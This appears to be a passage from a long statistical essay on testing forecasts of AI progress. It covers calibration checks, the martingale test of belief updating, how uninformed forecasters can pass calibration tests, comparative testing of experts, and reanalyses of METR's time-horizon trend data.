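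*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) gives an extreme case. An analyst fits a normal distribution to some data and uses the mean as the test statistic. Because the fitted mean was chosen to match the mean of the data, the p-value stays at 0.5 even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. Someone who fits a straight line to METR's chart and then checks whether the average error is close to zero makes the same mistake. The average error of the latest five systems would be a better test statistic, because all five can fall on the same side of the line if growth is speeding up.

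One of several remedies is to recalibrate the check, as Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) do in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*. They simulate many data sets from the prior and the model, run the whole check on each, and see where the p-value from the real data falls among the simulated ones. This makes the p-value uniform when the model is true, but it requires simulations within simulations.

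Another remedy is to fit the model on some of the data and check it on the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that checks on held-out data are calibrated under standard conditions. A related method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) leaves out one observation at a time and calculates a separate p-value for each. For forecasts of AI progress, the natural held-out data are the systems that companies release after the forecast.

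Some Bayesians may not need the correction. *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) notes that someone whose prior expresses real beliefs might not care whether a p-value is uniform for every possible parameter value. Someone who uses a prior only to make the analysis work should care, because without that uniformity they can't tell what a given p-value means.

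### Coverage, transform histograms and reliability diagrams

A forecaster who has made many forecasts can be tested on the outcomes alone, even if nobody knows how the forecasts were made. For forecasts of a quantity, the simplest test is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals.

Coverage ignores where in the interval the outcome fell and how far outside it a miss was. The probability integral transform keeps more of this information. For each forecast, the analyst takes the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred:

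$$u = F(y)$$

If the outcome is at the forecast median, $u$ is 0.5. If the forecasts are right, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many values should be roughly flat. A U shape means too many outcomes were in the tails because the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope means they were consistently too high or too low. B's three values are 0.999, 0.999 and 0.977. If B's forecasts were right, the probability of all three falling in the top tenth of the range would be 1 in 1,000, which suggests the forecasts were too low.

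For yes-or-no questions, analysts usually use a reliability diagram. They group the forecasts as in Murphy's decomposition and plot each group's observed frequency against its stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, because events given 90% happen less often than that and events given 10% happen more often. The reliability term in the decomposition is the average squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group.

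Neither picture shows the order of the results. If a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on every toss and the results are TTHHTTHH, the reliability diagram is perfect because half the tosses came up heads. To detect the pattern, an analyst would have to check whether each result helps to predict later ones.

### How many resolved forecasts does each check need?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 20 independent events. If 70% is right for all of them, there is about a 97.5% chance that 10 to 18 of them will happen. The point on the reliability diagram could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90% without being a sign of miscalibration.

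Let $p$ be the stated probability and $q$ the true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time, the binomial distribution requires roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p-q}\right)^2$$

forecasts. With $p$ = 0.7 and $q$ = 0.6, the fraction is 13.1, and its square is about 170. The table gives this figure with some others. For the last two rows the formula is too crude or doesn't apply, so those figures come from the exact distributions.

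| Check | Stated | True | Resolved forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point on a reliability diagram | 70% | 65% | 680 |
| One point on a reliability diagram | 70% | 60% | 170 |
| One point on a reliability diagram | 70% | 50% | 45 |
| Interval coverage | 90% | 80% | 85 |
| Interval coverage | 90% | 50% | 8 |
| Sum of squared errors | standard deviation 0.5 | standard deviation 1 | 6 |

A reliability diagram with ten groups would need ten times as many forecasts to detect errors of this size in every group. A transform histogram needs about as much data. With ten bars and 100 outcomes, each bar should contain ten outcomes, give or take three, so bars of 5 and 15 would not be unusual. Reducing the typical random variation to a tenth of a bar's height takes 900 outcomes.

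Gross overconfidence takes much less data to detect. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are right, there is only a 4% chance that five or fewer of the next eight outcomes will fall inside them. If the intervals contain the outcome only half the time, that chance is 86%. The test based on squared errors needs even less data because it uses the size of each error, which is how B could fail so clearly after three systems. But B's failure was unusually large. With only three systems, the same test would detect a model whose stated errors were half their true size just 58% of the time, so passing it would be weak evidence that a model is calibrated.

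Extreme probabilities are harder to test. Detecting that events given a 1% chance really happen 3% of the time requires about 300 resolved forecasts. To support a forecaster's 1% chance of a catastrophe, a track record would therefore need to include hundreds of comparable questions.

All these numbers depend on the outcomes being independent. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ forecasts contain about as much information about the average success rate as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred forecasts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Many questions about AI depend on the same few companies and the same underlying rate of progress, so a long list of resolved questions may provide a much weaker test than the same number of independent questions would.

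### A test that doesn't need the answer

Forecasters often revise their probabilities, and those revisions can be tested even when nobody has reached the milestone being forecast. If someone gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to give it 40% next week, on average, they should already be giving it 40%. A coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might give later. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

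It follows that changes of mind have to be paid for with knowledge. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability $p$, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that, on average, a coherent forecaster's movement equals the fall in their uncertainty. For a single change from $p$ to $p'$, the difference between the two is

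$$(p'-p)^2 - \left[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\right] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

The average of $p'$ is $p$, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the changes gives the result for a whole series.

Augenblick and Rabin's example is a person waiting to see whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Their probability starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

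Suppose a forecaster's probability for some AI milestone goes from 30% to 60%, then to 20%, then to 50%. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34. After changing their mind this much, the forecaster is slightly less certain than at the start, because the uncertainty, p(1 − p), has risen from 0.21 to 0.25.

One path proves little, even if it looks bad, because a coherent forecaster can receive evidence that points first one way and then the other. If the question resolves straight from 50%, the last step will add 0.25 whatever the answer, bringing the total movement to 0.59. The expected total for a coherent forecaster who starts at 30% is 0.21. Since movement can't be negative, the chance that such a forecaster has a total of 0.59 or more is at most 0.21/0.59, or 36%, and that limit is far too high to justify rejecting coherence. For a forecaster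 who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound requires a total movement of 5 to reject coherence at the 95% level, and a tighter one requires 2.69.

Pooling many paths gives a much stronger test. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take about nine paths like the one above. They applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose probabilities moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Careless reporting could produce excess movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the noise needed to explain the 20% would be implausibly large. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly equalled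 the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid fluctuations.

People who overreact to news or forget what they knew before typically show excess movement, while people who underreact or cling to their first impression typically show too little. *Martingale Score* (2025) looks for the second fault in AI systems, using questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket.

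A forecast can fall steadily without violating the martingale property. Suppose an event has a constant chance of happening at any moment, adding up to 20% over a year. After six months without it, the correct forecast for the rest of the year is 10.6%. The forecaster will have lowered the probability slightly nearly every day, as anyone could have predicted. But there was also a 10.6% chance that the event would happen in those six months and send the probability to 100%, and the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is 20%. A forecast that AI will reach some milestone by 2030 should usually drift down in the same way when there is no news. As a commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* points out, the property applies only to the probability itself, and log odds can drift even when the forecaster is coherent.

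Forecasters of AI milestones often publish a single date, which makes the test harder to apply. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changes in an expected value can be likely for some coherent forecaster. For expected dates, the total squared movement should on average equal the fall in the variance, so forecasters must also publish their uncertainty for the test to work. Someone whose distribution has a standard deviation of ten years should expect the squared changes in their mean date to add up to 100 by the time the milestone arrives. The squares of four two-year revisions add up to only 16. A median date doesn't have to be a martingale. A published probability for "by 2030", updated regularly, would be much easier to test.

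Passing the test shows that a forecaster is coherent, but not that they are accurate. A forecaster who updates perfectly within a completely wrong model will pass. So will one who never changes their mind, at least until the outcome is known and becomes the last step of the path. A well-calibrated forecaster can also fail. If someone interprets the latest evidence correctly but forgets everything before it, events they give 70% will happen 70% of the time, but their probabilities will keep moving without their uncertainty falling. When forecasters answer different questions, movement alone doesn't identify the worse one. Readers commenting on *exploring metaculus community predictions* discuss how probabilities move more on questions with surprising news, which are also harder to forecast.

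### The objection to testing a model alone

Many Bayesians distrust tests like these because, unlike likelihood ratios, they depend on data that did not occur. B's probability of 0.000065, for example, includes every result at least as bad as the one observed. Such tests also depend on when the analyst planned to stop, as in the earlier example of six attempts at a task. Someone who flips a fair coin up to 300 times, and may stop at any point after the first 30, can get a result below the usual 5% threshold about 21% of the time. The stopping problem is minor for B, because even if an analyst had checked it after each of the three systems, tripling the probability to allow for that would give only 0.0002.

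Choosing the statistic is also difficult, because almost any sequence has some pattern that would have been unlikely in advance. In an example from Arbital, a critic looks at the coin flips THHTTTHTT and objects that the first four read the same backwards, as do the next five. A fair coin does this only 1 time in 16, but the critic found the pattern after seeing the flips.

Strict confusion partly answers this, because it always uses the same statistic, the surprise. A commenter on Arbital's page replies that it is still "extra-Bayesian", since the expected surprise is an average over data that nobody observed. The commenter thinks users of strict confusion should admit this, but not that they should give up the method. For continuous data, surprise also depends on the scale, so it isn't a completely neutral choice. The same horizons can rank differently in surprise when measured in minutes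 instead of doublings.

A stricter Bayesian would say there should be nothing left to test. Gelman and Shalizi quote a textbook in which Mark Schervish writes that pure significance tests "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, anyone willing to consider other models should add them to the list, give them prior probabilities and calculate the posterior.

Gelman and Shalizi reply that no such list could ever be complete. Scientists also don't need a rival model to discover that their current one is failing. By 1900, before relativity or quantum mechanics existed, physicists knew that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble because it couldn't account for the orbit of Mercury or the photoelectric effect. Statisticians who model social networks likewise learned that some of their models were wrong before anyone had better ones. The fitted models matched the observed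 network on average, but simulations from them produced two types of network, neither of which looked anything like the real one.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing a statistic that would reveal the errors most damaging to the conclusions the analyst wants to draw. Passing the test counts in the model's favor only if the test was severe, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo for a test that would probably have detected the error if it were there. The check that used the mean to look for a Cauchy distribution wasn't severe at all. For extrapolating a trend in AI capabilities, a severe test would concentrate on the most recent systems and on forecasts made well in advance.

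This defence gives up one of the main arguments for Bayesian inference, which is that all its conclusions follow consistently from a single set of probabilities. An analyst who may discard the model after a bad check isn't following that scheme, because replacing the model isn't an update of those probabilities. Gelman and Yao accept that model checking destroys the coherence of Bayesian inference, but think checking is necessary. This seems right for forecasts of AI progress, since coherence within a set of models is of little use when none of them fits.

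A more practical problem is that every model is false in some respect, so every model will fail a test with enough data. If a coin has a 50.5% chance of heads, the result of a million flips will typically be ten standard errors from 50%, although a fair-coin model would be good enough for almost any purpose. Gelman and Shalizi agree and say the aim is to find out how a model fails rather than to prove that it does. The size and direction of the discrepancy therefore matter more than the p-value. B's typical error was 2.7 times its stated standard deviation, and all three of its forecasts were too low. Someone planning around B would need much wider intervals and probably higher forecasts.

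## Can an uninformed forecaster pass a calibration test?

Someone who knows nothing about the events they forecast can become well calibrated in the long run by choosing each forecast to offset earlier errors. A good calibration record therefore does not prove that a forecaster is informed. Under certain conditions, comparing two forecasters shows which one is informed, and this is the strongest theoretical argument for preferring comparisons, such as posterior odds, to absolute tests.

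### How to become calibrated without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration on any sequence of yes-or-no events, even one that an opponent picks to make the forecaster fail. They circulated the result in 1991 but didn't get it published until seven years later. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journals immediately rejected it because it "cannot be true".

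The forecaster has to choose its forecasts at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controls the weather and can predict each day's forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time. Every forecast will then be at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency of rain. Randomising prevents this, as long as the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the forecast that was drawn.

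*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes the simplest known method. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as multiples of 10%, and tracks the error of each one. The error is the share of days with that forecast on which it rained, minus the forecast. If some forecast has an error of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise they find two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. They pick one at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of the errors. Such a pair always exists, because it can't rain too rarely after a forecast of 0% or too often after one of 100%.

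Suppose the forecaster has said 40% on ten days, five of them rainy, and 50% on another ten, three of them rainy. The errors are +10 and −20 points, so they now say 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Counted in days, the 40% forecasts have had one rainy day too many, a gap of +1, and the 50% forecasts have a gap of −2. If $G$ is the gap of the chosen forecast $c$, and $a$ is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, the day changes the squared gap by

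$$2G(a-c) + (a-c)^2$$

The second term is never more than 1. The table shows $G(a-c)$, which is half of the first term:

| Forecast | Probability | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (gap +1) | 2/3 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 50% (gap −2) | 1/3 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Average | | +0.07 | +0.07 |

The average is the same whatever the weather does, and it is close to zero because the two forecasts are close together. Apart from this small remainder, the sum of the squared gaps grows by at most 1 a day, so the gaps grow only like the square root of the number of days and become negligible relative to that number. By contrast, someone who says 50% every day of a drought adds half a day to the gap each time, and their error stays at 50 percentage points. Foster and Hart prove that the long-run average error is at most 5 points with forecasts in multiples of 10%, and at most half a point with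 multiples of 1%.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster offsets its past errors and doesn't try to predict the weather. An earlier algorithm, in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999), also randomises only between neighbouring forecasts, which amounts to hiding the last digit. If the evaluator pools nearby forecasts smoothly instead of treating 69.9% and 70% as unrelated, the forecaster doesn't need to randomise.

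Hart's own proof is shorter but doesn't produce a method. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices, could be calibrated by announcing the true chance of rain each day. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games implies that the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

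### Is this kind of calibration worth anything?

Guaranteed calibration is useful to people who act on the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the miscalibration penalty vanishes under every bounded proper scoring rule (the log score is unbounded, so it is excluded). Someone who treats each forecast as the true probability will therefore do as well, in the long run, as if they had known how often the event occurred after each forecast.

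But the forecasts may have no resolution, which is the part of accuracy that shows expertise. Foster and Hart show how easily calibration can be improved without expertise, using a method they call "calibeating". Whenever an expert says 90%, a copyist states the share of events that have happened so far after the expert said 90%. The copyist's Brier score ends up as good as the expert's would have been with perfect calibration. If the expert is forecaster D, whose 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time, the copyist scores 0.075 compared with D's 0.09, even though all the knowledge in the copyist's forecasts comes from D.

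Foster and Hart suggest that good calibration may be common partly because hedging is easy. They mention the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project and the website FiveThirtyEight, where events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time across 107,962 forecasts. They don't think these forecasters hedge deliberately, and note that evaluators also judge them by Brier scores.

### Can a stricter test detect the uninformed forecaster?

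A natural response is to look for patterns that calibration ignores, such as whether rain is more common after a dry day than the forecasts imply. This doesn't solve the problem. As Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, recounts, Alvaro Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski proved that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test with two properties:

- The test gives its verdict after a finite number of outcomes.
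- Whatever process generates the outcomes, someone who knows and reports its true probabilities passes with a high probability, say 95%.

Someone who knows the test but nothing about the process can then also pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the data turn out to be.

The argument resembles Hart's. If Nature chooses between several processes at random, the resulting mixture is also a process, and the test must pass a forecaster who reports it. So the forecaster has a passing reply to each of Nature's strategies, and a minimax argument turns these replies into one strategy that passes against all of them.

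Pomatto gives an example in which the test is a likelihood ratio. The tester chooses a benchmark model and passes anyone whose model gave the outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. For ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster picks one set at random, declares it impossible, and slightly raises the benchmark's probabilities for all the others to compensate. They fail only if that set occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A comparison with a known benchmark is therefore just as easy to manipulate as a calibration test.

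With a fair coin as the benchmark, this forecaster wins by a factor of only 1,024/1,023. It would fail if the tester required a factor of 20, because if the benchmark is right, nobody has more than a 1 in 20 chance of beating it by that much. But the tester would then also fail an expert who correctly reported that the benchmark was right. The theorem implies that a test can't reliably screen out uninformed forecasters without failing some correct experts.

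*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes one exception. Good tests exist if the expert must state probabilities for every infinite sequence of outcomes, and so also state what they would have forecast after events that didn't happen. Real forecasters seldom provide all of these forecasts.

### Two experts, one of whom knows the truth

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that the problem largely disappears if there is a second expert. The tester prefers the expert whose forecasts gave the actual outcomes the higher likelihood. Either this likelihood-ratio test identifies the informed expert, with whatever reliability the tester wants, or the uninformed expert's forecasts were close to the informed expert's. The tester needs no knowledge of the process, and the number of outcomes required is fixed in advance. The theorem does, however,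 make several assumptions:

- At least one expert knows the true probability of each outcome, given everything that has happened so far, and reports it honestly.
- Both experts forecast the same sequence of outcomes.
- The uninformed expert may randomise and may know the test, but can't predict what the informed expert will say. Stewart identifies this as the reason that manipulation fails.

Comparing a forecaster with a rival can reveal a lack of information that a calibration test misses. In one example, a fair coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain will be 90% or 10%. Someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and no test of their forecasts against the weather can fault them, because without further information the weather is a series of fair coin flips. An expert who knows each toss's result says 90% or 10% accordingly. After ten days, the likelihood ratio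 in the expert's favour is typically about 40 to 1.

An uninformed expert whose probabilities are close to the truth takes many questions to detect. If the true probability is 50% on every question and the expert says 70%, the average log likelihood ratio reaches the equivalent of 20 to 1 after about 34 questions. If the expert says 55%, it takes about 600.

### Which comparison should the tester use?

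Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, started from properties that any comparison should have. The tester gives each expert a rank between 0 and 1, with the two ranks adding up to 1. Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose three axioms:

- Anonymity means that the ranks depend on the forecasts and not on who made them.
- A test is error-free if an expert whose model is right is unlikely to end up with a very low rank. More exactly, the outcomes that give an expert a final rank below 5% must be at most 1/19 as probable under that expert's model as under the rival's.
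- A test is reasonable if, when something happens that one expert thought much more likely than the other did, that expert has some chance of ending up with the higher rank.

Essentially only one test satisfies all three. If $f$ and $g$ are the probabilities that the experts gave to everything that happened, the first expert's rank is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

This is the posterior probability of the first expert's model for someone who starts with even odds between the two models. The axioms therefore lead to posterior odds without assuming that either model is true. Kavaler and Smorodinsky note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version of the likelihood-ratio test is anonymous and reasonable but not error-free.

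No test can always rank the correct expert higher. Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved in *On comparison of experts* (2017) that an error-free test must sometimes be indecisive if one expert rules out everything the other rules out. They also give a practical reason to compare experts, which is that a tester who rejects a lone expert still has to act on some model, perhaps the tester's own untested one.

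Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, compare forecasters with a cross-calibration test, which checks how often events happened for each combination of forecasts. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same questions, the long-run frequency can't match both. In the example with Nature's coin, the forecaster who always says 50% fails because it rains on 90% of the days when the other expert says 90%.

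An expert who knows the truth always passes cross-calibration in the long run. With such an expert present, an uninformed one fails for all but a topologically small set of true processes, though that set isn't necessarily improbable. Unlike a likelihood ratio, cross-calibration can also fail both experts. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a stricter version almost never passes two uninformed experts together, even when no informed expert is present, but it also fails some informed experts.

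But cross-calibration needs a lot of data. By the formula used earlier for reliability diagrams, it takes about 180 questions to distinguish a true frequency of 30% from a forecast of 40%, and each expert must give the same forecast on all of them. If each expert uses ten different probabilities, there are a hundred possible pairs of forecasts.

### Testing one expert against an imaginary rival

If only one expert is available, the tester can construct a rival forecaster. Pomatto assumes that the true process belongs to a known set, which he calls a paradigm, and rejects any forecast from outside it. The tester then imagines a Bayesian who puts a prior over the whole set, and passes the expert if the expert's model gave the outcomes a higher probability than the Bayesian did.

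For a coin with an unknown but constant chance of heads, the imaginary Bayesian could be the flexible model from the earlier example, which treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If 60 of 100 flips are heads, anyone who announced a chance between about 50% and 70% passes, so someone who picked a number at random had about a 20% chance of passing. With 6,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the passing range shrinks to about three percentage points, and the guesser's chance falls to about 3%. The trick of ruling out a single sequence doesn't work here, because no coin with a constant chance of heads behaves that way.

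Pomatto proves that a manipulation-proof test of this kind exists exactly when some prior produces forecasts that are far from every model in the set. He also shows that, for a given amount of data and risk of failing a true expert, some likelihood-ratio test is the hardest to manipulate. Some sets of models don't allow a manipulation-proof test. In an example from Stewart, the tester thinks the truth is equally likely to be either of two processes, and an uninformed expert can pass about half the time by picking one.

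Stewart's own test compares the expert's forecasts with ones based on the tester's real beliefs. To pass, the expert must beat the tester's forecasts and keep disagreeing with them. Without the second requirement, an expert could get ahead by luck and then copy the tester forever. An informed expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the truth alone, in which case the tester hardly needs an expert.

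### What if neither forecaster knows the truth?

For models of AI progress, the assumption that one expert knows the true probabilities is in doubt. Without it, a likelihood ratio still ranks the forecasters, but the top-ranked one may be uninformed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky say explicitly that their test doesn't determine whether either forecaster is correct. Pomatto's test has the same limitation because it assumes that the paradigm contains the truth, but the available trend models form an open set.

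An absolute test can show that the assumption that one forecaster is informed is false. The manipulation theorems make passing such a test weak evidence of knowledge, but failing is still informative because an expert who knows the truth rarely fails. In the example with three AI systems, model B ranked far above model A, but both made much larger errors than their stated uncertainty allowed. Neither model was an informed expert, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem doesn't apply to them, and B's lead doesn't show that B was informed.

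### Do published timeline models have the opportunity to cheat?

A forecaster who hedges needs many forecasts to guarantee good calibration. Hart proves that $N^3$ forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most $1/N$, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for a limit of 10 points, or about 760 with a tighter calculation. After eight forecasts, the guaranteed limit is 50 points, which anyone can achieve by always saying 50%. Hart also cites a proof that, apart from a constant factor, no strategy can guarantee an error below $T^{-0.472}$ after $T$ forecasts.

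To pass, an uninformed forecaster must also see how earlier questions resolved before answering later ones. A group that revised its timeline every three months would need 250 years to make 1,000 forecasts, even if it learned each outcome before the next revision. Someone who answers hundreds of short-term questions on a forecasting platform gets this feedback much faster, so a long calibration record there is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks.

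A forecaster can still manipulate the test with a fixed model and a short record. The forecaster who declares one set of answers impossible chooses the whole model in advance, needs no feedback, and passes with probability 7/8 after only three yes-or-no outcomes. Publishing the model prevents this in practice, because readers can inspect it. An exponential trend with three parameters can't rule out just one exact history, and readers wouldn't believe a timeline model that did so without a reason.

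Selection is a more realistic danger. If 16 people each publish a different set of answers to the same four yes-or-no questions, one will get all four right, even if they all guessed. Nobody has to randomise or intend to deceive, because readers produce the same effect when they later notice only the successful forecaster. Counting all 16 forecasts, including the forgotten ones, removes this effect.

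## Can the data on AI progress tell the rival trend models apart?

The existing data are enough to reject a few trend models of AI progress, but several others fit about equally well and give forecasts that differ by years. The data hardly distinguish exponential growth in time horizons from faster growth, and people who disagree about which is happening do so mostly because they have different priors.

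### Four curves fitted to the same tasks

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a standard method in educational testing. A student with a low mark may just have had hard questions, so the method uses the right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. Moss let a task's difficulty depend on the logarithm of the time people need for it, plus a random amount, because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others.

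Moss tried four shapes for the relationship between a system's release date and its ability. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve makes the growth superexponential. A power law can bend either way, though the fitted one bent upwards. A saturating curve levels off. The table shows the average forecast dates for two 50% horizons. Moss treats the longer one as a possible threshold for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.

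| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

The linear and quadratic models' forecast dates for reaching a 125-year horizon are two and a half years apart, and the saturating curve almost never reaches it. Yet the four models had nearly equal Brier scores on the existing data, and their predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points.

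Moss also fitted a model with a finite-time singularity, in which ability becomes infinite on some date. The posterior for that date was about the same as the prior. By Bayes' theorem, this means that METR's results were about equally likely under every date the prior allowed, early or late, so a singularity date taken from such a fit comes from the prior.

### Why a gap of six points is not a Bayes factor of 400

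Moss's predictive score, ELPD-LOO ("expected log predictive density, leave-one-out"), is the sum of the leave-one-out log scores that stacking also uses. A log Bayes factor is also a difference between two sums of log scores, but it uses only the earlier observations to predict each one, so its first few terms depend heavily on the prior. ELPD-LOO uses all the other observations for each prediction, so the prior hardly matters and a flexible model is penalized much less for its flexibility. A gap of 6 points in ELPD-LOO therefore can't be converted into odds of $e^6$, or about 400 to 1, as it could be with a log Bayes factor.

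The Bayes factor and the leave-one-out score can even favour different models. In the earlier example of 60 heads in 100 flips, the Bayes factor slightly favoured a fair coin over a coin with an unknown bias. Under leave-one-out scoring, the unknown-bias model gives each hidden head a probability of 60/101 and each hidden tail 40/101. Its total log score is −68.3, compared with −69.3 for the fair coin, so it leads by about 1 point. Someone who mistook that lead for a log Bayes factor would calculate odds of 2.8 to 1 in favour of the unknown-bias model.

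Hiding one AI system's result on one task, as is usual with models of this type, tests the trend only weakly, because the system's results on all the other tasks remain visible. Those results indicate the system's ability much more precisely than its release date does, so the shape of the trend has little influence on the prediction. The Brier score has the same limitation when it covers only existing systems and tasks. Hiding whole systems, preferably all the most recent ones, would test the trend better.

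### Noise where the curves separate

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older systems, the largest gap between the four scores fell to about 3 points. A kink in the data around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every smooth curve somewhat harder to fit.

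Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, questioned Moss's decision to treat METR's human times as exact, whether they were measured or estimated. An error in an estimate then makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length. This matters most for the 80% horizon, because a wider spread of difficulty means more tasks that a system will probably fail. For one recent system, Moss's 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task was about 5 minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes. Barry's Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss agrees that ignoring the noise in the human times makes the reported intervals too narrow.

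METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) estimates the noise in task lengths. About 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because a large upward error can put a task at the top of the list. A rough correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks instead lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Either reduction equals about three months of progress at the rate since 2023.

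Correcting for noise makes little difference to the 50% horizon for systems before Claude Opus 4.5. The error is therefore concentrated in the newest systems, where an accelerating curve separates from a straight line. Lee similarly argues that the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

Changing the tasks can also change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for systems since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its task suite. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have a measured human completion time.

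### A measurement model that ranks well and fails

Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to study how best to turn task results into time horizons. They compared measurement models, not trend models, and they don't dispute the exponential trend.

They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and scored it on the fifth, then rotated the groups. They used four proper scores: the log score, the Brier score, and elementary scores for thresholds near 50% and 80%. They calculated each score in three versions, which weighted tasks equally, weighted families equally, or used a weighting in between, for a total of 12 measures.

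Nguyen and Fithian's baseline was the version of METR's logistic curve with one slope for all systems. It beat METR's original curve on 11 of the 12 measures. They then tried two models in which difficulty doesn't have to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the point estimates for both were better than the baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For individual systems, the differences were usually too small to be statistically clear.

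The baseline did much worse on an absolute check. METR runs each system several times on each task. If the baseline's probabilities were right and the attempts independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. The baseline gives every task of the same length the same chance of success, so six attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success should all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. In reality, most results are all or nothing, as GPT-5's were on tasks of about two hours.

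This failure was discovered without a rival model, and the baseline's good ranking against METR's original curve did not reveal it. The failure is limited, because the average success rate at each task length can be right even if repeated attempts are strongly correlated. But six attempts that nearly always agree contain little more information than one, so a trend model that multiplies likelihoods as if the attempts were independent will overstate the evidence and produce odds that are too extreme. One of Nguyen and Fithian's two models avoids this by including a correlation between attempts.

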